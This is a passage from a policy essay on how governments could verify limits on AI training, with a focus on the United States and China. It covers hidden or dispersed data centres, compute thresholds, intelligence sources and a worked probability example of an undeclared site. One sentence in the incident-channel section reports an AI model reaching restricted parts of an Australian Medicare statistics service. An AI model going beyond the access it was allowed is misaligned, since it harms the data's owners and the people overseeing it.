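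Underground construction is also slow and expensive, which matters more for computers than it did for missiles. A tunnel that takes four years to finish may need different cooling than its designers planned, because the chips will have changed. So a government in a hurry would probably prefer an ordinary building.

### Many small sites

Scher and Thiergart expect that a party breaking a limit on training would spread the run over many data centers, perhaps with as few as 5,000 chips at each. Twenty such sites would have 100,000 chips in total, but each would draw only about 6.5 megawatts. Sites of that size fall into the gap in Clymer's sample, where nobody has published a test.

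Splitting training across distant sites would slow it down. Chips that train a model together have to exchange their results repeatedly, and long-distance links carry far less data than the cables inside a building. Engineers can reduce the traffic by letting each site work alone for longer between exchanges, but this may make the training less efficient. A party that lost half its computing power this way would need twice as long, or twice as many chips, to do the same training.

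It would also need twenty of everything else, including buildings, power connections, maintenance crews and deliveries. Suppose that each site has only a 5 percent chance of discovery. The chance that a foreign agency finds at least one is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This assumes that the discoveries are independent. The sites could share a supplier or a design that analysts learn to recognise, so finding one could lead to the rest. But a single small site would be weak evidence of a large violation. Its owner could call it a university cluster that somebody forgot to report, and the agency might never connect it with the other nineteen.

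Scher and Thiergart conclude that governments may have to monitor even relatively small data centers. The draft agreement on superintelligence goes much further and would require monitoring of any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s. Nobody could enforce this rule with satellites, since 16 chips fit into two ordinary servers, so enforcement would depend on tracking the chips themselves.

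If the parties could track every new chip, a hidden project would have to use chips made before the agreement. *How to Catch a GPU* points out that the parties would then need to search for hidden sites only once, at the start. Of the 20.2 million advanced AI chips it counts worldwide, the paper estimates that about a million would remain unaccounted for after a thorough effort to trace their owners, and it uses this figure as a rough upper bound on the largest hidden cluster. The bound is loose because the untraced chips probably belong to thousands of small owners. Over the years, the hidden chips would also wear out and fall behind newer ones, but they could still become more dangerous if better algorithms let their owner do more with them.

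### Telling training from serving users

A declared data center already has a building, power, cooling and staff, so a party that misuses one leaves almost none of these traces. It could add an undeclared hall of AI chips to a site full of ordinary servers, or run unreported work on its declared chips. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* warns of "a large leap" from locating a data center to determining how its owner uses it.

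Most of the chips that train models can also run finished models to answer users' requests. The main difference is in how the chips communicate. During training, thousands of chips keep exchanging corrections to the model so that they all work on the same version. To answer requests, a small group of chips can run each copy of the model, and little besides text has to go in or out. Scher and Thiergart therefore suggest wiring chips in groups of, say, 128, with outside connections fast enough for text but too slow for training. This would be fairly easy to arrange, but the other party would have to go inside the facility to check it.

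Outside observers cannot intercept the data that chips exchange because it travels through cables and optical fibres inside the data center, unlike a missile's telemetry, which is sent by radio.

Power use might help a little, because demand from users may rise and fall with the working day, while a training run tends to continue through the night. But a deceptive operator could fill the quiet hours with other work. Scher and Thiergart see better prospects if the inspecting party gets temporary access to the code to learn what each activity looks like in the power readings.

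Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, give two examples of how a company might divide its computing. In one, the company uses 66 percent to make its models more capable. In the other, it has agreed to slow down and uses 20 percent for this and 51 percent to serve customers. A satellite image of its data centers might look the same in both cases. Dean and Larsen propose that companies log every job and let auditors check the logs. They concede that the basic version would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown, but they think additional measures could limit the error to about 6 percent even if a company tried to cheat.

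Even 6 percent of a large company's computing may be too much to leave undetected. If a company with a million H100-equivalents could hide 6 percent of them, the hidden 60,000 would be enough for a training run of 10²⁶ operations in about seven weeks.

An agreement may also contain rules unrelated to the amount of computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* gives the examples of a ban on certain biological data in training and a requirement to test a model for dangerous abilities before releasing it. A training run that broke either rule could use the same chips for the same number of days as one that followed it.

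Companies do not release every model they train, so testing the ones they sell does not show everything they have built. 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes three internal models from August, September and November 2026 that the American developer Anthropic had not released. Anthropic's own measurements put the November model well above its best public one. Outsiders learned of these models because Anthropic chose to publish a chart. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* acknowledges that "the world can't see what's going on inside AI labs" and proposes to publish how the company allocates its computing.

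### The time needed to reach a limit

A forbidden training run can be short. The time it takes is

time = limit ÷ (H100-equivalents × 10¹⁵ × utilization),

where 10¹⁵ is an H100's speed in operations a second and utilization is the share of it that the chips achieve in practice. Google's Omaha site, with an estimated 199,000 H100-equivalents, would reach 10²⁶ operations in about 15 days at 40 percent utilization. Other sizes and limits give very different times at the same utilization:

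| H100-equivalents | 10²⁵ operations | 10²⁶ operations | 10²⁷ operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 199,000 | 35 hours | 15 days | 5 months |
| 100,000 | 3 days | 29 days | 9½ months |
| 10,000 | 29 days | 9½ months | 8 years |
| 1,000 | 9½ months | 8 years | 79 years |

These figures are approximate. The figure of 10¹⁵ assumes 16-bit arithmetic. H100s work about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, so a developer who trained in 8 bits might need only half as long. Breakdowns and false starts would add to the time.

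Even a site as large as Omaha would need several months to reach a limit of 10²⁷ operations, which would give a foreign government that long to notice something. With a limit of 10²⁵, it would have a day and a half. Both periods are shorter than the delay in the SCC case of the SA-5 radar, which the United States asked about more than a year after the first signals.

A finished training run also leaves little behind. The radar near Krasnoyarsk stood in the wrong place for years while the two governments argued about it, and the Soviet Union could settle the matter by tearing it down. After a training run, the chips can go back to serving users the same day, and the resulting model is a file that its owner can copy and store almost anywhere. A party that asked for a forbidden model to be destroyed would have trouble confirming that no copy had survived.

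A party could also hide a forbidden run by spreading it out over time. A data center could give the run a tenth of its chips, or stop it whenever someone seemed to be watching and restart it later. At Omaha, a run of 10²⁶ operations on a tenth of the chips would take about five months, while the other nine tenths did legal work.

### Does training compute measure what matters?

Limits on training compute are useful only if dangerous models need a lot of it, and there is some reason to doubt that they do. In December 2026, Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, disclosed in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that most of the Claude models the company released that year, including some that advanced the state of the art, had taken fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. He said that outside estimates had typically been too high, and that better algorithms had contributed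 more than additional compute to the recent growth in abilities.

Epoch AI's *How many AI models will exceed compute thresholds?* (2025) projected ten models above 10²⁶ operations by 2026. Kaplan's statement is consistent with that projection, which covered all developers, but it shows how uncertain such numbers are even for an American company that sells its models to the public. A foreign analyst who knew exactly which chips Anthropic used could still have overestimated the training compute by assuming the chips spent more time on training than they did.

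IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), another Chinese news report, adds an explanation from Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders. He said that a regulatory threshold of 10²⁶ operations could miss some highly capable models, and that since June the company had recommended 10²⁵ instead. He believed that Anthropic trained its models more efficiently than its competitors and that the lower threshold would therefore affect it more than most. The disclosure has some credibility because it invites more regulation of Anthropic itself. His claim also implies that other developers may need more computing than Anthropic to train models of the same quality.

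For an AI agreement, a lower limit on training compute would cover more models but be harder to verify. A limit of 10²⁶ operations would permit most of the models that Anthropic released in 2026. A limit of 10²⁵ would cover more of them, but a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents, about the smallest that the published literature expects a search to find, could exceed it in a month. *How to Catch a GPU* compares draft agreements, four of which set definite limits. One would forbid training above 10²⁴ operations, one above 10²⁵ and two above 10²⁷, though the last two would also require a licence above 10²⁵.

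Anthropic's data also show how much a model can improve after pretraining, the first stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict text, and developers measure its progress by the size of its errors. According to Radar Digital's *Anthropic compares Claude training with OpenAI's*, the successive models Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet had almost the same pretraining error but scored 130, 133 and 140 on the company's index of abilities. Most of the difference came from reinforcement learning, a later stage in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success. This is good evidence against limiting pretraining alone, but weaker evidence against limiting total training compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too.

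A party that cheats could avoid most of the training by starting from a finished model. The draft agreement on superintelligence therefore sets a separate limit of 10²³ operations on further training of existing models. Sixteen H100s could perform that many operations in about six months.

### Why large-scale computing may still be necessary

Kaplan's disclosure started an argument among supporters of limits on computing. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on compute verification. The comment referred to Plan A, a proposal in AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* to delay superintelligence until 2040 while making all AI research public. Publishing better algorithms seems safe only if someone monitors every cluster big enough to use them dangerously. Another commenter concluded that covert projects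 would be easier than Plan A assumes, and that a pause could not last as long.

Vladimir Nesov replied on the same page that Kaplan had spoken of most models, not all, and that the most capable ones might well have taken more than 10²⁶ operations. Nesov guessed that Claude Fable 5.0, one of Anthropic's strongest models, needed three times that amount, and that the algorithms developed since then were about three times as efficient. If so, training an equally capable model today would still take about 10²⁶ operations, and training a better one would take more. These figures are one person's guesses, but the distinction between most models and the best ones is sound, since an agreement would mainly concern the best.

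Kaplan still regards computing as perhaps the most important resource in AI research. A leading developer uses only a small part of its computing for the final training run. A company with a million H100-equivalents at 40 percent utilization performs about 1.3 × 10²⁸ operations in a year, so a run of 10²⁶ would use less than 1 percent of them. The rest goes to serving users, training other models and running the experiments that produce better algorithms. MIT FutureTech's *How Much Would It Have Cost Claude Shannon to Train Claude Opus?* argues that many of the essential ideas in AI existed long before anyone could test them, and that researchers might have found the rest sooner with more computing power. On this view, a party that gave up large-scale computing would eventually run short of new algorithms as well.

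Some algorithms also work best at a large scale. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example in which a technique makes training 1.1 times as efficient in a run of 10²⁰ operations but four times as efficient in a run of 10²⁵. A small hidden project would then gain less from a published discovery than the large developer that made it.

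These arguments are convincing about developers at the frontier, but less so about a party that follows behind. Such a party could copy published methods, or steal unpublished ones, and skip most of the experiments. If Plan A worked as intended, it would make this easier by putting all the research in the open. A government that hid 100,000 chips probably could not stay ahead of the rest of the world for long, but it might manage to train a model that everyone had agreed not to train.

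How long any fixed limit would remain useful depends on the pace of algorithmic progress, which researchers measure in different ways. If a certain ability takes 10²⁶ operations today, a hidden site with 10,000 H100-equivalents would need nine and a half months to reach it. If algorithms become three times as efficient in a year, the site will then need about three months. The LessWrong post *catch up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year* gives much higher estimates of progress. In the comments, its author accepts that one result corresponds to a 16- to 26-fold fall in cost each year. After a 16-fold fall, the hidden site would need 18 days. A commenter argued that the estimate was too high, partly because developers of later models are more likely to have trained them to do well on the tests used, and the author agreed that this was an important limitation.

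*Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models* (2025) warns that continued progress of this kind may limit what governments can achieve by controlling computing. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* acknowledges that nobody can forever prevent a given ability from spreading. It describes verification mainly as a way to monitor the most advanced models, so that governments can understand new abilities and prepare defences before many others have those abilities. Governments that need more time could restrict chip production, though this would be costly.

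### Informants and intercepted communications

Perry expected early warning of a new Soviet missile to come from informants and intercepted communications, and early warning of a forbidden training run would probably come from similar sources. An engineer at the data center may know what the chips are doing, which a picture of the roof can't reveal, and an intercepted message between managers could show that they hid it on purpose.

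*Verifying International Agreements on AI* lists national intelligence, including human sources, interception and hacking, as one of six independent ways to check compliance. Governments have long experience with these methods and may be able to use them without the other party's cooperation, but the paper calls their effectiveness unclear. It makes a similar point about whistleblower programmes, whose success depends on how many people take part in a violation and how loyal they are.

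A simple calculation shows why the number matters. Suppose that each person who knows about a secret project has a 0.5 percent chance of revealing it in any given year. With 200 people, the chance that at least one does so is

1 − 0.995²⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63,

but with 20 people it is only about 10 percent. The real figures are anyone's guess, and they are unlikely to be independent. A government that selected its staff for loyalty and watched them closely could lower the risk for everyone at once, while a political crisis could raise it. Still, a party that spreads its chips over many small sites would probably have to let more people into the secret, even if each site needs only a few. AI researchers who suddenly change jobs or disappear from public view could also give a project away, and two of the eight sets of proposals in *How to Catch a GPU* include monitoring their employment.

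Interception may be most useful against dispersed computing. Twenty sites that train a model together have to keep exchanging large amounts of data over long distances. Encryption would hide the contents, but an agency with access to the lines might notice that several unremarkable buildings were sending each other similar amounts of data at regular intervals. The operator could disguise the pattern with dummy traffic, though this would use extra bandwidth. *How to Catch a GPU* gives no estimate of the size at which signals intelligence stops working, on the grounds that concealment can suppress the signals.

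Hacking could reveal the most. An agency that got into a data center's management system might be able to read which jobs had run, on how many chips and for how long. This would be about the closest equivalent to intercepting telemetry from a missile test. But the victim would probably regard the intrusion as an attack, and could not easily tell whether the intruder wanted to read the logs or steal the model.

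## Would the United States and China see each other equally well?

The Soviet Union could learn about an old American missile silo from county records, but the United States had few such Soviet records to read. Graybeal drew a general lesson from this in 1979, telling the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the differences between a closed and an open society bear directly on monitoring and make the relative importance of NTM "significantly different". He did not say for whom, but he clearly implied that a government needs NTM more when it is watching a closed society.

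The SCC could work despite this inequality because the Interim Agreement limited launchers, and both countries could count those from space. Monitoring would be more complicated under an AI agreement between the United States and China. China can read a great deal about American data centers, while the United States has better access to the companies that make advanced chips. Neither country can tell from outside what the other's chips are computing.

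### Data centers in an open and a closed country

Imaging satellites probably give neither country a decisive advantage. Both have large military fleets, and China's commercial Jilin-1 constellation alone has more than a hundred satellites. The United States may still have sharper cameras, but commercial images are already sharp enough for an analyst to count the fans on a cooling tower. The evidence for a comparison is thin because neither government publishes how well its best satellites perform or how reliably its analysts find data centers.

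Analysts also need to interpret what they see, which is somewhat easier for Chinese analysts. They can learn the method from Epoch AI's public database and check their results against American permits. American analysts have to apply rules derived mainly from American buildings to Chinese ones, and they have fewer documents they can use to catch mistakes.

Permits helped analysts check what they had seen at American sites such as Omaha and Memphis. Some records are available in China too, and Epoch AI used a local government notice in its study of Huawei's data center at Horinger. But China's revised Counter-Espionage Law, in force since July 2023, covers documents and data that bear on national security. Someone who collected such notices for a foreign government, or even a foreign research group, could be taking a serious risk.

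Company accounts differ less between the two countries than one might expect. Alibaba and Tencent are listed companies and publish their capital spending, as Google and Microsoft do. There are gaps for Huawei and ByteDance, which are not listed and are very important to Chinese AI.

The difference in press freedom is much larger. Reporters Without Borders ranked the United States 57th and China 178th out of 180 countries in its 2025 index. Local opposition and a commissioned flight exposed xAI's extra turbines in Memphis within months. A Chinese newspaper would find it hard to publish a similar story about a site Beijing considered sensitive. Foreign analysts did visit a campus in Ulanqab in 2026, but the authorities can decide which sites visitors see.

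American openness has limits that matter for an agreement. Public information is mostly about buildings and money, so outsiders can misjudge how much compute a company uses for training. They tended to overestimate Anthropic's until the company corrected them, and Chinese analysts would have had no better basis for a guess. The US government could also classify a project and keep its permits out of public files. Residents and reporters might still notice the project, but China could not count on them to find a site on a military base.

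### The records of chip companies

The United States has the advantage in tracking the chip supply. It has the sales records and export filings of American companies, and it can ask for help from Taiwan, where TSMC is based, and from the Netherlands, where ASML builds the lithography machines that print circuits onto silicon. ASML's records show which machines it has delivered to Chinese factories. Analysts could use these records to estimate the most chips China can produce, although they would still have to guess how many of the chips work.

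Washington cannot compel the Dutch or Taiwanese governments to share such records. It has persuaded both to cooperate on export controls, which suggests they would at least consider a request. In November 2026 the United States signed an agreement on AI supply chains with nine countries. A Chinese foreign ministry spokeswoman, when asked about the agreement, objected to "closed and exclusive small circles" in AI, as 曾 (2026) reports in *外交部：关于中美元首会晤双方保持着沟通*.

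China has a narrower view of the American chip supply. It can read Nvidia's accounts, but Google keeps most of its own chips rather than selling them, so its revenue is a poor guide to how many it has. Zhongji Innolight and other Chinese manufacturers supply many of the optical modules that connect chips in American data centers, and a large cluster needs many of these modules. Beijing could use the manufacturers' order books to estimate roughly how fast American computing is growing, though it probably could not tell where the chips are.

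The American advantage is also shrinking. Scott Bessent, the US Treasury Secretary, said in November 2026 that Chinese companies were ordering few of Nvidia's H200 chips while China tried to build its own, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). If Chinese companies buy from Huawei instead, American licence records will cover a smaller share of their computing each year. The smuggling estimates vary widely, which suggests that the records were already far from complete.

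Export controls produce some of this information, because a company applying for a licence has to name its customer. If an AI agreement relaxed the controls in return for limits on training, the United States could lose some of what it knows about China's chips just when it needed to check compliance. The agreement would have to replace the licence records with some kind of declaration.

### How unequal sight could distort the questions

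Suppose that each country has twenty sites that look as if they might break an agreement. If China notices 80 percent of the American ones and the United States notices 40 percent of the Chinese ones, then

American sites in question = 20 × 0.8 = 16,

Chinese sites in question = 20 × 0.4 = 8.

China would have twice as many grounds for complaint, even though both countries had behaved identically. If China had forty such sites instead of twenty, the totals would be equal, hiding the fact that China had more suspicious sites. For chips, the bias would probably favor the United States, since it sees more of the supply.

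The SCC had a similar difficulty because the Soviet side wanted the two lists of topics to be about equally long. A government that sees less of the other's activity may add weak questions to its list to avoid looking like the only side accused. This wastes time, but the larger danger is that politicians will treat the number of questions on each list as a score.

The two countries would also differ in how much of their evidence they could show. A Chinese question about an American site might rest on a public permit, which the Chinese commissioner could present. An American question might rest on an intercepted message or a source inside a Chinese company, and the American commissioner would have to withhold the most persuasive part. China's questions could then seem better supported even if the United States knew more.

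Because of American export controls, an honest answer to a question from the United States could hurt China even if China had kept the agreement. If the United States asked about a building that seemed to hold 20,000 more Nvidia chips than China had declared, the explanation might be an innocent reporting mistake. But if China confirmed that the chips were there, American investigators could start looking for whoever had sold them, and the company using them might lose its supplier. Under SALT in the 1970s, the Soviet Union could explain that its extra silos were for launch control without exposing anyone to American prosecution.

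China would have reason to take this seriously. AsiaOne reports that the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on advanced chips three days before Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. The new rules also covered overseas data centers where Chinese companies rent computing power. Analysts quoted in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the curbs to test the détente between the two governments. A Chinese official asked about chips that month could reasonably have wondered whether the question came from an arms controller or an export enforcement officer, and sometimes it would come from both, because they would use the same records.

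Questions that reveal inside knowledge of a company might also suggest espionage. That suspicion already exists on the American side. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026), a news report, describes an allegation that a businesswoman close to Nvidia's then chief executive was a Chinese intelligence asset. China's foreign ministry called the accusations "groundless", and Nvidia said its board had no reason to believe that company secrets had been compromised. If a Chinese commissioner asked an unusually precise question about Nvidia's deliveries, Washington might put more effort into finding the leak than into answering.

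Each country needs a fair chance of noticing a violation large enough to matter, but it can tolerate the other having more detailed intelligence. The inequality becomes serious if one country believes that its own small breaches would be exposed while the other could get away with large ones.

### Chinese views of NTM and sovereignty

China raised this sort of objection while negotiating the Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty of 1996. Its diplomats resisted letting a country use its own NTM as grounds for an on-site inspection, partly because only a few countries had advanced NTM. The final text allows NTM evidence obtained in line with international law, but 30 of the 51 members of the treaty's executive council must approve an inspection. When China signed, it declared that it opposed any abuse of verification that infringed its sovereignty, including abuse through espionage or human intelligence.

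That position is thirty years old and concerns nuclear tests. China's satellites have improved greatly since then, so the complaint about unequal technology is somewhat weaker for imaging, though China could now make it about chip records. The objection to human intelligence is still a problem for anyone who counts whistleblowers as NTM.

Recent Chinese statements on AI give only general principles. In September 2025 Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu called for "sovereign equality" and for equal participation and decision-making in AI governance, according to the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *Vice Foreign Minister Ma Zhaoxu Attends the United Nations High-level Meeting* (2025). In a negotiation, Beijing could use these principles to support mutual observation, in which each government accepts that the other is watching, or equally to demand that nobody collect information on Chinese territory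 without consent.

Chinese scholars have tended to write about practical cooperation. In September 2026, an essay from Tsinghua CISS, a security research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, urged both governments to move quickly and give their dialogue a clear purpose. Another document from the centre warns that, because major powers mistrust each other, one could mistake an AI-enabled cyber incident for deliberate escalation. That is a reason to talk early about ambiguous events, which was also one of the SCC's purposes, though not yet a reason to let the other side's intelligence agencies supply the topics.

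### The incident channel and the dialogue

The United States and China have agreed on a channel for AI incidents and a regular dialogue. Neither the channel nor the dialogue has a compliance role, and the two governments have not agreed on any limits on AI development that a compliance body could apply.

In May 2026, Trump and Xi agreed in Beijing that their governments would hold talks on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* notes that Beijing presented this as a formal result of the summit, while Washington initially issued no parallel statement. It also predicts that concerns about access, verification and relative advantage will make the talks vulnerable.

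On 20 September Bessent proposed that each government alert the other to AI incidents serious enough to count as national security events. He wanted to move "from opaque to more transparency", as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *The US has proposed an AI incident alert system to China*, but he described a means of communication, not a treaty. The US trade representative, Jamieson Greer, said the talks excluded export controls on chips, the subject Beijing most wanted to reopen.

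Both governments announced the channel and the dialogue on 26 September, after Xi's state visit to Washington. Their statements are nearly identical except for the name of the technology. The White House wrote of a "Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" and the Chinese government of an "AI Dialogue" (*U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI*, 2026). *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) reports that the American text does not define an incident. *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November* (EconoTimes, 2026) reports that by mid-November the governments had not said publicly who would staff the channel or what either side should do after an alert.

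Unlike a compliance question, an alert begins with the government that had the incident, so intelligence is useful only if that government stays silent. Here, too, China has more to reveal because its society is more closed. OpenAI has publicly disclosed that one of its models got into restricted parts of an Australian Medicare statistics service in June 2026, so China could read about it without any alert channel. The United States could be less confident of learning about a similar Chinese incident from the press, so it would gain more from reliable alerts.

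The Cold War offers a precedent for putting alerts and compliance under one commission. Besides the SALT agreements, the SCC handled a 1971 agreement on reducing the risk of nuclear war, in which the United States and the Soviet Union promised to notify each other immediately in certain cases. Buchheim told the Senate Foreign Relations Committee that the commission had negotiated a protocol, in effect from March 1977, to speed up these messages. An AI incident channel could likewise come under a commission later, if the United States and China first agreed on something for the commission to check.

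One Chinese commentary comes close to proposing such a rule. 玉渊谭天's *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, from an account linked to China's state broadcaster, suggests that the two sides should agree on which incidents to report, how quickly, and what happens when a government fails to report one. If they did, the United States could ask why China had not reported an incident that American agencies had noticed, and the channel would also serve, in a small way, to check compliance. However, the commentary describes possible topics and does not claim that the United States had accepted them.

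American officials have been wary of going that far. Stan reports that Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, said dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance". Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026) reports that in Shenzhen in November Trump again rejected global AI regulation while Xi called for cooperation on safety. A bilateral commission without a judge would fall far short of global governance, since each government would keep its own intelligence and make its own decisions. But the administration might resist limits on training, and without them such a commission would have no work to do.

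The institutional setting is also unsettled. China's commerce ministry said that the first AI dialogue, in September, took place under the two countries' economic and trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). At an earlier meeting in Geneva in May 2024, the United States was represented by technical experts and China by political and foreign policy officials. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* calls this a mismatch. The SCC avoided such a mismatch because its charter gave both delegations the same tasks. In a trade forum, a negotiator might also drop a well-founded compliance concern in exchange for a tariff cut.

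The next exchange was due in November. *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* reports that Bessent said he expected the two sides to compare ways of testing advanced models before release. On 24 November, five days after the leaders met in Shenzhen, 财新网's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026) still described the exchange as scheduled for that month, so the summit apparently did not count as the exchange. It is unclear whether the delegations met in the last days of November.

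Bessent said that Trump and Xi had agreed at the summit that no major military operation should start without human involvement. Udinmwen (2026) reports in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* that neither government has explained how this would work. Compliance would also be almost impossible to check from outside, because a satellite photograph of a missile launch would look the same whether an officer or a computer had made the decision.

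### A joint paper on verification

*US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) draws on past cooperation between countries to examine what the American and Chinese governments could verify together. The Safe AI Forum, a nonprofit that organises international discussions of AI safety, published the paper on 24 November, and its twelve authors include Chinese and American researchers. It starts by turning broad goals into "concrete, checkable claims" and discusses three complementary approaches: oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based verification.

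In the wider literature, oversight usually means that people such as auditors examine a developer's work. A proof is technical evidence, often cryptographic, that lets a developer show a statement is true without handing over the model or its data. Infrastructure means the chips and data centers, which could contain devices that record how the owner uses the hardware. For example, a developer might claim that a training run stayed below 10²⁶ operations. An auditor could inspect the logs, the developer could prove that the logs match the finished model, or a device in the data center could have counted the operations.

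On this understanding, all three approaches are cooperative measures. Emphasizing such measures leads to a different kind of commission, though it does not mean rejecting NTM. A government using NTM decides for itself what to look at and needs no claim from the other side, whereas cooperative measures require the two governments to agree first on the claim and on who may check it. But cooperative measures also let the governments give each other equal access, however much their newspapers, permits and chip companies differ.

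Even with equal access on paper, both countries would still need to trust the tools. China might suspect that a monitoring device designed in California was a listening device, and an American company would have the same worry about one designed in Shenzhen. Shih and colleagues therefore also consider how the two countries could develop verification methods that both would trust. They acknowledge that some methods are more mature than others and that practical arrangements will need more research, testing and discussions with officials and industry.

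Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) take a more demanding approach in their draft agreement on superintelligence, under which the United States and China would lead a coalition that restricts AI training. They treat verification as essential because the parties do not trust each other, and they rely heavily on tracking chips. Most of the companies whose records would reveal the existing stock of advanced chips are American or based in countries friendly to the United States, so China would have good reason to ask for access to those records before declaring its own chips.

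## How could an AI commission turn intelligence into a question?

No AI commission exists yet, so only an invented case can show how one might turn an intelligence finding into a question.

### A hypothetical case: an unreported 150-megawatt site

Suppose the United States and China have agreed to report every site with more than 10,000 H100-equivalents. American analysts notice a large industrial building in northern China that is not on the Chinese list, and they estimate from its substation that it draws about 150 megawatts. The roles could also be reversed, with China asking about a building in Texas.

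If the building is an AI data center, its computers would use about 107 of the 150 megawatts, going by Epoch AI's usual allowance for overhead. That would power about 51,000 H100-equivalents if the chips are like those at Huawei's Horinger site, or 130,000 if they are like those at Abilene. At 40 percent utilization, the site could finish a training run of 10²⁶ operations in three to eight weeks.

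Before looking closely, the analysts put the chance that the building is an undeclared data center at 5 percent, which means odds of 1 to 19. A sharper image then shows rows of cooling units. Suppose this equipment is ten times likelier at an undeclared data center than at other buildings of this kind. The odds rise to

1/19 × 10 = 10/19,

which is a probability of 10/29, or about 34 percent. Thermal images taken over several weeks show the same heat by day and by night. If steady heat is three times likelier at an undeclared data center, the odds become

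10/19 × 3 = 30/19,

or about 61 percent.

The same result is easier to picture with a thousand buildings. Fifty are undeclared data centers, and 40 of those have the cooling units, as do 76 of the other 950 buildings. Among the buildings with cooling units, steady heat shows up at 36 of the 40 data centers and about 23 of the 76 others. So about 59 buildings show both signs, and 36 of them are undeclared data centers. The rest may be bitcoin mines, cold stores or chemical plants.

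A government that accused the owners of all 59 buildings would be wrong 23 times. If it instead asked what the buildings were for, it would get 23 innocent explanations and have good reason to look harder at the other 36.

All the numbers are invented, and the result depends heavily on the starting figure. The same two signs raise a starting chance of 1 percent to 23 percent and a starting chance of 10 percent to 77 percent. The factor of ten for cooling could also be much too high in a region with many ordinary data centers, which have the same cooling units and steady heat but no AI chips to report.

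### Counting the same sign twice

Multiplying the two factors is correct only if the signs are independent, and they probably are not. Owners install large cooling systems because their buildings give off a lot of heat, often around the clock. Among innocent buildings with such cooling, perhaps 75 percent rather than 30 percent have steady heat. If 90 percent of the data centers have steady heat too, the second factor falls from 3 to 1.2, and the probability rises only from 34 to 39 percent.

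Electricity would be an even worse choice for a third sign. The power a building uses ends up as heat, so a steady load on the power line mostly confirms what the thermal images have already shown. If the analysts multiplied by three again, they would reach 83 percent after learning almost nothing new. A newspaper report based on the same satellite picture would mislead them in the same way. A record of chip deliveries to the building would be much more useful, because it would come from a separate source and provide evidence about what is inside.

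### How strong must the evidence be?

One way to set a standard is to compare the harm from the two possible mistakes. A question is worth asking when

p ÷ (1 − p) > harm of a needless question ÷ harm of missing a violation,

where p is the probability of a violation. If missing an undeclared data center is as bad as asking ten needless questions, the government should ask whenever p is above about 9 percent. Suppose, on the other hand, that a false accusation does nine times as much harm as failing to accuse a real violator. An accusation then needs more than 90 percent. Nobody can measure these harms precisely, but 61 percent lies well between the two thresholds, and even the cooling units alone would justify a question.

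A low threshold would still lead to many questions about innocent sites (ten out of eleven if the probability of a violation were exactly 9 percent). Each question would show the other government what American analysts find suspicious. Writing a percentage into the agreement would also start arguments about how each side had calculated it. The parties could more usefully require each question to specify a place, an observation and the rule that the activity might break. American officials would then use something like the SALT I interagency review to decide what to ask.

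*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* sets a low standard for raising questions and a higher one for inspections. A party may raise concerns about "ambiguous situations", a phrase close to the wording of the SCC's charter, but inspecting a suspected site requires "credible information about dangerous AI activities". Under the draft, the Executive Council, which at first consists of the United States and China, judges that information.

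The draft also sets deadlines. The other party must acknowledge a concern within 36 hours and explain the matter within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. The SCC, by comparison, had to meet only twice a year. The draft's commentary suggests that even five days may be too long. In that time, the building in northern China, with 130,000 H100-equivalents, could complete almost a quarter of a 10²⁶ FLOP training run.

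### What a party would have to declare

The building's absence from China's list is suspicious only if the building holds enough AI chips to require reporting, and no satellite can count those chips. China could answer that the site was below the limit.

The American case would be stronger if both countries had to list every data center above 10 megawatts, whatever chips it contained. The United States would then need to show only that the building was a data center. SALT I's negotiators chose to limit launchers rather than missiles for a similar reason. Cooling units at an unlisted building would also be stronger evidence, because most ordinary data centers would be on the list and could no longer explain them. But the list would be much longer and would include sites that serve banks, telephone companies and armed forces.

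The draft agreement on superintelligence focuses on chips. Within 120 days, each party must register the location, type and quantity of all AI chips in clusters larger than 16 H100-equivalents, along with serial numbers where available and details of how the chips connect. It must update the register at least every 90 days. If updates were the only requirement, a new site with 51,000 H100-equivalents could finish a run of 10²⁶ operations in about 57 days, before the party had to register it. The draft therefore also requires 14 days' notice of any movement of AI chips, and a central technical body must approve the move. This rule covers chips already on the register, but not those a party never registered.

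Governments may object that the locations of data centers are sensitive. Baker points out that nearly all states have disclosed their nuclear energy facilities, and that the United States and the Soviet Union even told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were. Under START they exchanged coordinates and site diagrams in a classified agreement. These precedents suggest that governments can share sensitive locations with each other, but they are less reassuring for a company that wants to keep its plans from competitors.

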